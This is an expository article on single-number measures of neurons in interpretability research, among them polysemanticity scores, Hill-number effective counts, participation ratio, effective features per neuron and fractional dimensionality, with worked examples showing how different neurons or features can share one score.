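# Single-number summaries of neurons in interpretability research: what they measure and what can replace them

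## Neurons, features and the properties a score combines

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an artificial neural network between its input and its output. Many of its methods start from the neuron, the smallest part of a network with its own value, and many describe a neuron with one number, such as a polysemanticity score, a selectivity index, or a measure of how crowded the space around it is. Researchers take this number to indicate how cleanly the neuron represents one thing. But the number combines several distinct properties, and two neurons with equal scores can differ in most of them.

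### Neurons, directions and superposition

Each layer of a network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, and a neuron (or unit) is one entry in that new list. At each input position, the neuron takes one value, called its activation. An input position is a token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model and a patch of the picture in an image classifier. Each neuron has its own incoming and outgoing weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The incoming weights determine what raises the activation, and the outgoing weights determine how the activation affects later layers.

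In the image classifier ResNet50, for example, one neuron in the penultimate layer has high activations on images of lipstick and on images of wild boars, and another responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both cases, citing 2024 work by Dreyer and colleagues.

Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as lipstick or wild boars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) model features as directions. The activations of two neurons give a point on a plane with one axis per neuron, and the activations of a thousand neurons give a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point moves in that direction. If the direction lies along one neuron's axis, that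 neuron alone represents the feature; otherwise, several neurons represent it together.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features and monosemantic if it responds to only one. Superposition is a proposed cause of polysemanticity. A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all orthogonal (at right angles). A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of many dimensions has room for a very large number that are almost at right angles. The overlap between directions causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important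 ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, at oblique angles, because rare features seldom occur together and interference therefore causes little error.

To undo superposition, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, its dictionary. Each learned unit, called an SAE latent, has its own direction and activation, so it can be scored in the same ways as a neuron. Neurons are still relevant, however. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders, relatives of the SAE that learn a sparse approximation of a layer's computation. Many of their learned units were near copies of single neurons, and in late layers these copies account for more than half of the activations.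 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) recommends explaining as much as possible with neurons before moving on, because so little is known about the properties of the true features.

### Six properties under one name

A score for "how polysemantic" a unit is may depend on any of the properties below. The right-hand column applies each question to the lipstick-and-boar neuron. In most rows, the images that activate the neuron are not enough to answer the question.

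| Property | Plain question | The lipstick-and-boar neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many features drive the unit? | At least two. Weaker responses to other things would not show among its strongest images. |
| Evenness | Does it respond to them equally, or mostly to one? | Boars might raise the activation as far as lipstick does, or half as far. |
| Relatedness | How close are the features in meaning? | No evident link, unless both share a shape or texture that people overlook. |
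| Overlap | How closely do the features' directions align? | The two directions could stand at right angles or at a narrow one. |
| Co-occurrence | How often do the features appear in the same input? | Photographs of a boar with a lipstick are presumably rare. |
| Effect | What does the unit do to the network's output? | It might raise the score for lipstick, for boar, for both or for neither. |

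The number of features a neuron responds to is hard to separate from how related they are, because counting features requires deciding what counts as one. In an example from *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to many unrelated features and traces the looser term "multifaceted", for neurons with many types of feature, to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. In language, a neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers seems to combine two concepts, but it may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a confound that earlier work on polysemanticity had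 not examined.

Whether two triggers seem related also depends on what the observer knows. If a unit tracked the entropy of a gas, its activation would rise when the gas warms and when two separate gases mix, and someone without the concept of entropy would record two unrelated triggers. The matter is clear only in synthetic data. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that if the experimenter generates the features independently of one another, a neuron that represents a combination of them is polysemantic beyond reasonable doubt.

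How much features interfere with each other depends both on how much their directions overlap and on how often they occur together in the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the smallest case, in which two features are stored in a single dimension and point opposite ways. A simple nonlinear readout recovers both exactly unless both are present at once, when they cancel. Suppose they occur independently. If each is present in one input in ten, the readout fails on one input in a hundred. If each is present in one input in a hundred, it fails on one in ten thousand, even though the overlap is the same. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure of interference that combines the features' directions with statistics of how they are used. It distinguishes frequent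 weak interactions from rare strong ones, and interference that helps a reading from interference that spoils it.

Co-occurrence can have opposite effects on polysemanticity in a network and in an SAE. Inside the network, features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives polysemantic SAE latents from features that often occur together. That derivation does not depend on the features being correlated. For example, two independent features that each occur in 90% of inputs are uncorrelated but occur together in 81% of inputs.

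Definitions of polysemanticity differ most in how they treat a neuron's effect on the output. Elhage and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also requires that interventions on the neuron's activation influence the network's behaviour for each of the concepts. A neuron that fired for boars and lipstick but affected only the lipstick output would be polysemantic under the first definition but not the second. In the small networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), the polysemantic neurons apparently apply much the same small correction to the output for every feature. Counting the features involved would make these neurons look highly mixed, even though their effect on the output is simple.

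### Why polysemanticity does not establish superposition

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons well, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must represent several. But finding polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition, since they can arise in at least four other ways.

A neuron can respond to several features simply because the coordinates are rotated. Suppose two features each lie along one neuron's axis. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, as Shi and colleagues point out, but the directions are still at right angles, the layer has lost no information, and reversing the rotation restores two monosemantic neurons. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* presents polysemanticity in general as a consequence of this freedom to choose coordinates.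 That claim is too strong for layers that apply an activation function to each neuron separately, such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The neuron axes in these layers are special (they form a "privileged basis"), and features have some reason to line up with them, though it is unclear how strong that reason is. When features are rare, misalignment may do damage mainly on the few inputs where two of them occur together, so the pressure towards alignment can be slight.

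Sometimes a neuron mixes inputs because the computation uses the mixture. For example, a network can multiply two independent numbers using their sum and difference. A researcher who varies one number at a time will then find a neuron that fires when either number is large, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has room to represent each number separately. One could reply that the sum and difference are the real features, and that the researcher was looking for the wrong ones.

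A network may also represent a property in some form other than a direction. In the image classifier InceptionV1, multiplying one layer's activations by a constant changes the meaning in later layers, even though the direction of the activations stays the same. If strength carries meaning as well as direction, a neuron can help code unrelated properties even when there are no more features than dimensions. In an extreme case, the network has no features at all. It memorises its data in something like a lookup table, with the answers stored in patterns of bits spread over many neurons. Theorists have constructed such networks, but these often need weights so large or so small that ordinary training would probably never find them.

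The remaining route to polysemanticity is chance, which has the most explicit evidence. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows with theory and experiments that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are ample neurons for every feature, which it calls incidental polysemanticity. Weights are random before training, so each feature happens to correlate slightly more with one neuron than with the rest. If training rewards sparse activations, that neuron gradually becomes the only one representing the feature. Two unrelated features may start out most correlated with the same neuron, which can then come to represent both.

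The expected number of such accidents can be calculated in a toy model. 256 features form 32,640 pairs, and in a layer of 256 neurons each pair has a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a winner, which makes about 128 collisions. In about half of these, both features push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and one of them loses the neuron. In the other half, they push it in opposite directions, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, and the sharing persists, leaving about 64 polysemantic neurons. With 4,096 neurons, the same calculation still gives about four, and training runs over this range of sizes agreed with it fairly closely. However, the toy inputs never contain two features at once. Where features do co-occur, sharing a neuron raises the loss and training can undo it, so the rate in a full-sized network could be much lower.

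Whether this case counts as superposition also depends on the definition. Two features that share a neuron with opposite signs have overlapping directions, even though the layer has dimensions to spare. The definition used here excludes the pair because the features do not outnumber the dimensions. Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping directions and recoverable feature values, so their definition seems to include the pair. They separately measure the number of recoverable features per dimension.

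According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause of polysemanticity contributes in a trained network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists superposition, misaligned directions and redundancy from training noise as competing hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. The cause matters in practice because rotating the coordinates will recover every feature if the features are orthogonal and only misaligned with the neurons, but not if they outnumber the dimensions. In that case, recovering them requires a larger dictionary of the kind an SAE learns. A neuron can have a high polysemanticity score in either case.

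### Several quantities, one value

Any smooth rule that combines several independently varying quantities into one number must give the same value to many different combinations. For example, *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) defines a polysemanticity index as the product of three scores. They measure how cleanly the image patches that most activate a neuron fall into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled classes, and how distinctly each cluster matches a verbal description. Each score lies between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as chance level.

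A neuron might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on the three parts, for a product of 0.405. Its clusters are clear and match the classes, but they match verbal descriptions no better than chance. Another neuron might score 0.74 on all three parts, moderately above chance on each, and its product would also be 0.405. Someone who sees only the products would treat the two neurons as alike.

A change in a score is as ambiguous as the score itself. If the average score of a layer falls during training, the neurons may have lost features, they may respond less evenly to the same features, or the features may have become more closely related. A neuron that loses one of its features but responds more evenly to the rest may keep the same score, because the two changes can cancel.

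Researchers still have good reasons to want one number. The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 307,000 neurons. When GPT-4 wrote short explanations for them, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203. Nobody can inspect the rest by hand, but researchers can sort them by score to decide where to begin. Gupta and Kumar offer their index as a quick way to pick candidates for slower analysis.

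A single number also makes comparison possible. Gupta and Kumar report higher values in the late layers of ResNet-50 than in earlier ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares whole populations of neurons as models grow. It looks for trends in selectivity and does not treat monosemanticity and polysemanticity as fixed formal definitions. Lecomte and colleagues call for research that quantifies the tradeoff between a network's performance and its polysemanticity, which requires a number for polysemanticity. Training requires a number too, because standard methods minimise a single quantity. Anyone who wants to train directly for cleaner neurons has to express "cleaner" as a term in that quantity.

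### Three kinds of data behind the scores

Scores draw on three kinds of data, and each kind leaves some rows of the table out of reach.

Weights are the most direct source of information when the experimenter knows which feature each weight belongs to, as in a toy model. Researchers can use them to compute overlap, for instance as fractional dimensionality, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a dimension is dedicated to a feature. The weights alone do not show how often two features occur together in the data. In real models, researchers must first estimate the feature directions, perhaps with an SAE, and errors in the estimate carry over to the score.

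Labelled inputs make it possible to compare a neuron's responses across classes. Class selectivity, for example, compares the response to one class with the response to the others. Labelled data are suited to measuring how many classes a neuron responds to and how evenly, but only for classes in the label set. If "lipstick" is a label and "wild boar" is not, the neuron from ResNet50 may look like a lipstick detector.

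Top-activating inputs, those that activate a neuron most strongly, need no labels. They can reveal an unexpected pairing, and they are the starting point for methods that split one neuron's behaviour into several explanations, such as *NeuronScope* (2026), which clusters activations. They omit the neuron's behaviour at moderate activations. Gupta and Kumar used the 50 strongest patches for each neuron, so a feature that produced many moderate activations but no extreme ones would not count towards their index.

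Finding out what a unit does to the output usually requires changing its activation and observing how the network's behaviour changes. Some causal tests instead provide evidence about what drives a neuron. Gupta and Kumar, for example, swap patches of an image and measure the neuron's activation. The definition in Barez and colleagues concerns the neuron's influence on what the network does.

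## Counting how many features a neuron responds to

Counting the features a neuron responds to is easiest when the experimenter has created the features and can switch them on one at a time. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, uses such a setting. Its inputs contain 512 artificial features, each usually present in 1 input in 64, so a typical input has about eight of them. A fixed random projection compresses the 512 feature values into 64 numbers. A small network, usually with one layer of 1,024 neurons, has to recover the original values.

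### A score based on the largest response

After training, the experimenters present each feature alone, at a strength of 1, and record how strongly every neuron responds. Each neuron then gets a score:

*r* = (largest response) ÷ (sum of all positive responses)

A neuron that responds to a single feature has *r* = 1, and one that responds equally to *n* features has *r* = 1/*n*. The denominator includes a constant, 10⁻¹⁰, to avoid division by zero. As a side effect, a neuron that responds to no features gets *r* = 0, so the lowest score in a network may belong to such a neuron.

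The three researchers generally call a neuron monosemantic if *r* is above 0.999, though they describe the exact threshold as arbitrary. This threshold is strict, because the responses to the other 511 features must add up to no more than about a thousandth of the largest response. Many neurons in their networks score at or very near 1, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect them, but it does matter for a few features. In the network trained with the highest learning rate (the size of each training step), 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The other 4 had neurons with *r* between 0.9 and 0.999, so a threshold of 0.9 would have given every feature a monosemantic neuron.

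Networks trained with different learning rates made equally small errors, yet the number of neurons above the threshold varied widely. To check that *r* measured what they intended, the researchers plotted every neuron's response to every feature. Many neurons with high scores responded to only one feature, while some with low scores responded to a large fraction of the 512 features.

Researchers studying a real network have no list of its features and no way to present one feature alone. A photograph of a lipstick also contains a colour, a background and perhaps a hand, and no common scale defines what it means for a lipstick or a boar to be present "at a strength of 1". Researchers therefore use substitutes such as top-activating inputs, as *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* notes, or take their list of features from an SAE.

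### Two neurons with the same score

Very different neurons can have the same *r*, even with a complete list of responses. Suppose one neuron responds with 1 to each of two features, and another responds with 1 to one feature and with 0.1 to each of ten others. For both neurons, the largest response is 1 and the responses add up to 2, so *r* = 0.5.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a habitat where some are common and others rare. In 1973 Mark Hill introduced a family of counts, now called Hill numbers, that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. To apply them to a neuron, we divide each response by the total to get its share. The two-feature neuron has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and the eleven-feature neuron has one share of 0.5 and ten of 0.05.

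The Hill number of order *q* comes from raising every non-zero share to the power *q*, adding the results, and raising the sum to the power 1/(1 − *q*). At order 2, for example, the squared shares of the eleven-feature neuron add up to 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275. The exponent is −1, so the count is 1/0.275, or about 3.6. Order 1 would require a division by zero, but the values approach a limit there, the exponential of the shares' Shannon entropy. (To get the entropy, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add the results and reverse the sign.)

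| Order | Calculation | Responses of 1 and 1 | One response of 1, ten of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of non-zero shares | 2 | 11 |
| 1 | Exponential of the entropy | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1 ÷ sum of squared shares | 2 | 3.6 |
| Infinite | 1 ÷ largest share | 2 | 2 |

All of these are effective numbers. If a neuron responds equally to *n* features, the effective number is *n* at every order, so a value of 3.6 means the neuron's responses are as diverse as 3.6 equal ones. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical study of such measures, proves that the effective number falls as the order rises unless all the non-zero shares are equal.

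The bottom row of the table shows why *r* does not distinguish the two neurons. Factoring the largest share out of the sum turns each term into a share's ratio to the largest, raised to the power *q*. The largest share contributes 1 at every order, while the terms for smaller shares shrink towards 0 as *q* grows. In the limit, the count is 1 divided by the largest share, as *Diversity in Biology* (2019) derives. Apart from the tiny constant, *r* is the largest share, and therefore the reciprocal of the infinite-order count. Ecologists already called the largest share the Berger–Parker index, though *Entropy and Diversity* uses that name for its reciprocal.

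Weak responses therefore affect *r* only through their total. Ten responses of 0.1 lower it as much as one response of 1 or a thousand of 0.001. A researcher who uses *r* is assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that the number of weak responses does not matter.

The choice of order can reverse a ranking. A neuron that responds with 1 to each of three features has a count of 3 at every order. The eleven-feature neuron has counts of 11, 6.3 and 3.6 at orders 0, 1 and 2, but only 2 at infinite order, so it looks more polysemantic than the three-feature neuron at the first three orders and less polysemantic at infinite order. Reversals like this are common in ecological data. *Entropy and Diversity* cites a survey of marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the order decides which site is more diverse for at least 53 of the 120 pairs. Anyone who picks the order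 after seeing the results can, consciously or not, pick one that supports the conclusion they want.

The right order depends on the purpose. Order 0 counts even the faintest response in full, so measurement noise can inflate it, and few responses in a real network are likely to be exactly zero. It can also hide an extreme imbalance. There are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of individual apes are human, so order 0 gives 8 while nearly every other order gives almost exactly 1. High orders suit a researcher who wants to know whether one feature dominates a neuron. A researcher who plans to switch the neuron off has more reason to use a low order, because each of the ten weak responses is a possible side effect.

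### The participation ratio and the choice of shares

The order-2 count, also known as the participation ratio, can be computed without shares, as the square of the summed responses divided by the sum of the squared responses. For the eleven-feature neuron, this is 4/1.1, or 3.6 again. If pairs of units of response are drawn at random, with replacement, the participation ratio is the average number of pairs needed to get one in which both units belong to the same feature. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

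The name doesn't specify which shares go into the formula, and published uses differ. In neuroscience, the shares are usually portions of the variance in a population's activity, one for each independent direction of variation. The result is a number of dimensions for the population of neurons. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) reject these shares for measuring superposition. A layer of *N* neurons varies along at most *N* independent directions, so the count can never exceed *N*, even if the layer represents many more features.

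Shares can also come from squared responses. Squaring shrinks weak responses relative to strong ones, so the eleven-feature neuron then has one share of 0.909 and ten of 0.009, and its participation ratio drops from 3.6 to 1.2. The two-feature neuron stays at 2. A reported participation ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the shares came from responses, squared responses or variances.

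*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* uses the same logic as *r*, but with squared quantities. For each SAE latent, it computes the cosine similarity between the latent's direction and that of every known concept, squares these values, and subtracts the largest square from 1. It then averages the results over the dictionary. If the concept directions are orthogonal, as the paper's toy theory assumes, the squared cosines of a latent built from those concepts add up to 1, so each can be read as one concept's share of the latent.

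A latent that mixes two concepts equally scores 0.5 on this measure. A latent that mixes one concept at strength 1 with ten at 0.1 scores 0.09, close to the 0 of a perfectly monosemantic latent. The two tie under *r*, but on this measure the one with eleven concepts looks much purer. Like *r*, this measure requires a list of the true concepts, so it works directly only on synthetic data.

### Effective features per neuron in a layer

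Bereska and colleagues use effective numbers to measure superposition in networks whose features nobody knows in advance. They compute the measure in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on a layer's activations, or take one that already exists.
2. Run many inputs through the network and add up each latent's activation over all of them.
3. Divide each latent's sum by the total for all latents to get its share, and take the order-1 count of the shares. This is the number of effective features, *F*.
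4. Divide *F* by the number of neurons in the layer, *N*.

The result is the number of effective features per neuron. If a layer of two neurons represents five equally active features, *F* is 5 and the measure is 2.5. A value above 1 indicates superposition under the paper's definition.

Unlike the shares behind *r*, these shares depend on how often a latent is active as well as how strongly, and this difference can matter as much as the order. In the toy network, the experimenters present every feature once, so a feature's frequency has no effect. If we instead add up the eleven-feature neuron's responses over a dataset in which each of the ten weak features is ten times as common as the strong one, all eleven features have equal shares, and every order gives 11.

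The measure did well in toy models, where reference values could be taken from the models' own weights. In 100 models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, the values computed through an SAE had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. The researchers then applied the measure to networks without known features. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, about 21,000 latents were active for one early layer. The paper gives two effective feature counts for that layer, 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. The layer outputs 512 values, so these counts correspond to about 11 and 20 effective features per neuron. Either count indicates heavy superposition, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact value.

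On a modular addition task, the number of effective features fell sharply during training, when the network began to answer unseen problems correctly. Bereska and colleagues also trained image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs, which contain small alterations designed to cause errors. On two-class tasks, this training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. On ten-class tasks, it mostly reduced the number, by up to 60%, although wide networks still gained features. If superposition caused vulnerability to such inputs, as earlier work had suggested, the training should have reduced the number in every case.

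Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. That interpretation is doubtful if features are directions. In their example, a network has 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most are rarely active. Keeping 1,000 directions at right angles still takes 1,000 dimensions, however rarely the network uses them. In their discussion of limitations, they more cautiously describe the measure as a proxy for the complexity of a representation and recommend it for comparing networks measured in the same way.

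Even a perfect value for the layer would not show how many features a given neuron responds to, because the calculation ignores which neurons respond to which latents. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 200 equally active features, so that the measure is 2. Half of the neurons might represent one feature each while the other half share the remaining 150, or all 100 neurons might share all 200 features. Rotating the layer's coordinates can also turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones without changing the measure. If the SAE's directions rotate with the layer, the latents' activations stay the same, and so does the number of effective features per neuron.

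The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. Marshall and Kirchner had earlier found that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons, which protects the feature when some of them are switched off. In the experiments of Bereska and colleagues, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the redundant copies take up space, leaving room for fewer features. If that is right, a layer can have a lower value while its neurons are harder to interpret.

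### What a count leaves out

All of these counts treat any two features as equally different. A neuron that responds equally to poodles and terriers gets a 2, the same as one that responds equally to lipstick and wild boars. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists requirements that ecologists have proposed for diversity measures, including that merging two identical species should leave diversity unchanged and that diversity should fall as species become more alike. Hill numbers meet neither requirement because their formula does not include similarity. The paper develops measures that include it, but applying them to a neuron would require deciding how similar its features are, such as poodles and terriers.

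Counts also handle negative responses badly. Shares cannot be negative, so the sum in *r* leaves negative responses out. In the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues, neurons that two features share with opposite signs would therefore have *r* = 1, the same as a perfectly monosemantic neuron. Using absolute values would count the missing feature, but would treat a feature that suppresses the neuron like one that activates it.

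A count based on one feature at a time can also miss responses to combinations. Suppose a neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 0.5 and sets any negative result to zero. Feature A contributes 1, and features B and C contribute 0.4 each. Alone, A produces a response of 0.5, while B and C produce none, so *r* = 1. But B and C together produce a response of 0.3, even without A. How much this matters depends on how often B and C occur together, which the score does not include. The monosemantic neurons in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* subtract a moderate constant in this way, which suppresses weak responses to single features and so raises *r*. A count also does not reflect how much the features' directions overlap.

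The most serious problem is that the count depends on the list of features. Suppose a neuron responds with 1 to "dog" and 1 to "lipstick", giving a count of 2. A larger dictionary might replace "dog" with four latents for different breeds. If each breed alone produces a response of 1, the count rises to 5 at every order and *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the neuron hasn't changed. Summing responses over a dataset reduces the effect, because the four breeds then divide the share that "dog" had. If they divide it equally, the infinite-order count stays at 2, but the order-1 count still doubles to 4.

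Bereska and colleagues tested for this effect in networks with 64 hidden neurons, using dictionaries from half to 16 times that size. SAE training penalizes latents for being active. With a moderate penalty, the number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty, the number kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into ever finer parts. The levelling off is encouraging, but the small artificial task limited how many meaningful features there could be, and a language model has no obvious limit of that kind.

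Even at a fixed dictionary size, the list of features varies from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in the random seed that sets their initial weights. It pairs up the latents of two SAEs and treats a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely match its partner's. Many of the latents without a close match are still interpretable. A single run therefore misses features that another would have found, and the count for a neuron that responds to one of them would depend on the seed.

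Some features may be hard to count because they are not single directions. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) model features as single directions but note that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, such as concepts of time, which can lie on a circle in activation space. If the days of the week form such a circle, a neuron that responds to several days could be counted as responding to one feature (the circle), two (its dimensions), or several (the individual days).

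## Measuring how crowded a feature's direction is

A count of features doesn't measure how much their directions overlap, so researchers compare the directions. They use several formulas for this, some of them called "crowding", and which of two features is more crowded can depend on the formula.

### Fractional dimensionality

The best-known formula comes from the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each feature *i* has a weight vector *W*ᵢ, with one entry for each dimension of the layer. The vector points in the feature's direction, and its length reflects how strongly the network represents the feature. The feature's fractional dimensionality is

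*D*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|⁴ ÷ Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The dot product *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ is the amount that feature *j*, when present at a strength of 1, adds to a reading along *W*ᵢ. It equals the two vectors' lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are at right angles and negative when the angle is larger. The denominator sums the squares of these amounts over all features, and the numerator is feature *i*'s own term in that sum. *D* is therefore feature *i*'s share of everything a reading along its direction can pick up.

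A feature at right angles to all others has *D* = 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions each have *D* = 1/2, because they share one dimension equally. If their lengths are instead 1 and 0.5, the longer one gets 0.8 of the dimension and the shorter one 0.2. A feature that the network has not learned has a vector of length zero, and its *D* is 0 by convention. A value near 0 can thus belong to a crowded feature or to one that is hardly represented.

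In a toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that *D* clustered at a few fractions, each matching a geometric figure. Features at the corners of a triangle had a *D* of 2/3, those at the corners of a tetrahedron 3/4, and those at the corners of a pentagon 2/5, because five features share two dimensions equally.

Scherlis and colleagues use the same formula in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and call the result the feature's capacity. In their statistical interpretation, *D* is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and a reading along its direction, provided the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. At *D* = 0.5, half of the variance in the reading comes from the feature and half from other features.

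Real features differ in how much they vary, but *D* ignores this because its formula contains only weights. Suppose a feature has one exactly opposite partner with a hundredth of its variance, perhaps because the partner is very rare. The feature then accounts for 99% of the variance in its reading, but *D* is still 0.5.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all features in a layer add up to at most the number of dimensions. In their toy model, the network has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, and the weights determine how important each feature is. The best network gives no capacity to the least important features, a whole dimension to each of the most important, and divides the remaining capacity among those in between. How many features fall in between depends on how rare they are. If every feature is always present, with values spread evenly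 around zero, no features share dimensions. If each is present in one input in ten, a feature shares dimensions when its importance is between about 12% and 100% of the level needed for a whole dimension.

The budget also means that an SAE dictionary with 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions cannot have an average *D* above 1/16. If a researcher trains a dictionary twice as large on the same activations, the limit falls to 1/32. Values of *D* from dictionaries of different sizes are therefore not comparable.

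### A score for features, not for neurons

Fractional dimensionality (*D*) describes a feature and does not measure how many features a neuron responds to. The weight matrix has one column per feature and one row per neuron. *D* compares one column with the others, while a response-based score such as *r* uses the entries in one row.

If every neuron responds to only one feature, no two columns have a non-zero entry in the same row, so all the columns are at right angles and every represented feature has *D* = 1. But neurons can still be polysemantic when every *D* is 1, because rotating all the directions together changes what the neurons respond to without changing any *D*.

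Low values of *D* also don't determine how many features each neuron responds to. Suppose 100 features share 50 dimensions and each has *D* = 0.5. They may form 50 opposite pairs, with each pair at right angles to all the others. A rotation can then line up each pair with one neuron, so that every neuron responds to two features. Or the 100 directions may form a single group that does not split into separate subspaces. Scherlis and colleagues point out that neurons then respond to many features at once, whatever the rotation. Their toy model produced one large group of this kind, whereas the networks of Elhage and colleagues often produced small ones.

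### Three features with the same score

The same ambiguity exists for a single feature. Suppose that all directions have length 1, so that *D* is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines to the other features. Consider three features:

- One has a single partner that points in exactly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −1.
- Another has ten neighbours, each at a cosine of 0.316.
- The last has a hundred neighbours, each at a cosine of 0.1.

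The remaining features in the layer are at right angles to the one we are scoring. The squared cosines add up to 1 in each case (1 × 1, 10 × 0.1 and 100 × 0.01), so all three features have *D* = 0.5.

Other measures of overlap do distinguish them. Neighbor crowding, a recent measure for SAEs, is the mean cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors. Another measure is the largest absolute cosine between a feature and any other, and its average over all features is the mean maximum absolute cosine. The last row of the table shows the consequences for a network, assuming that each feature is present in 1% of inputs, at a strength of 1 and independently of the others.

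| | One opposite partner | Ten neighbours at 0.316 | A hundred neighbours at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional dimensionality | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean cosine to the ten nearest neighbours | 0 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Largest absolute cosine | 1 | 0.316 | 0.1 |
| Inputs with a false reading after a ReLU, when the feature is absent | None | 10% | 63% |

The feature with ten neighbours is the most crowded by mean cosine, but the one with an opposite partner is the most crowded by largest absolute cosine. By mean cosine, that second feature is not crowded at all, because the mean leaves out its partner. A cosine of −1 makes the partner the furthest feature away, so the ten nearest neighbours are features at right angles.

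For a purely linear reading, the three cases should have the same *D*, because the other features add a variance of 0.0099 to the reading in each. *D* is also enough in the toy model of Scherlis and colleagues, whose neurons square their inputs. The interference part of that model's loss depends only on the squared dot products, so each feature's contribution can be calculated from the feature's length and capacity.

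With a ReLU, the three differ. A partner feature with the opposite direction causes an error only when both features are present and cancel, as in the two-feature case that Shi and colleagues describe. Here, this happens in only 1% of the inputs that contain the scored feature. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found that their networks tended to learn negative interference where possible.

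Positive neighbours cause false readings instead. Each of the ten neighbours produces a reading of 0.316 when the scored feature is absent, and at least one of them is present in about 10% of inputs. Each of the hundred neighbours produces a reading of only 0.1, but at least one of them is present in 63% of inputs.

A network can suppress small errors by subtracting a constant before the ReLU. Subtracting 0.1 removes the effect of any one of the hundred neighbours, so a false reading requires at least two to be active at once, which happens in 26% of inputs. The network would have to subtract 0.316 to do the same for the ten neighbours. That cuts false readings to 0.4% of inputs, but it also reduces the reading of the feature itself from 1 to 0.68, unless the network lengthens some vectors to compensate. Which of the two features is worse affected therefore depends on how much the network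 can subtract without weakening the feature's own reading too much, and none of the three measures includes this.

### Typical overlap and worst overlap

Fractional dimensionality adds up all of a feature's overlaps, while the largest absolute cosine uses only the largest. Elhage and colleagues note that the corresponding quantities, the first in their own analysis and the second in compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements), are two ways of measuring the size of the same list of overlaps. An effective number of partners, calculated from the squared cosines, would be 1, 10 and 100 for the three features, and would show how many others each one overlaps with, which *D* leaves out.

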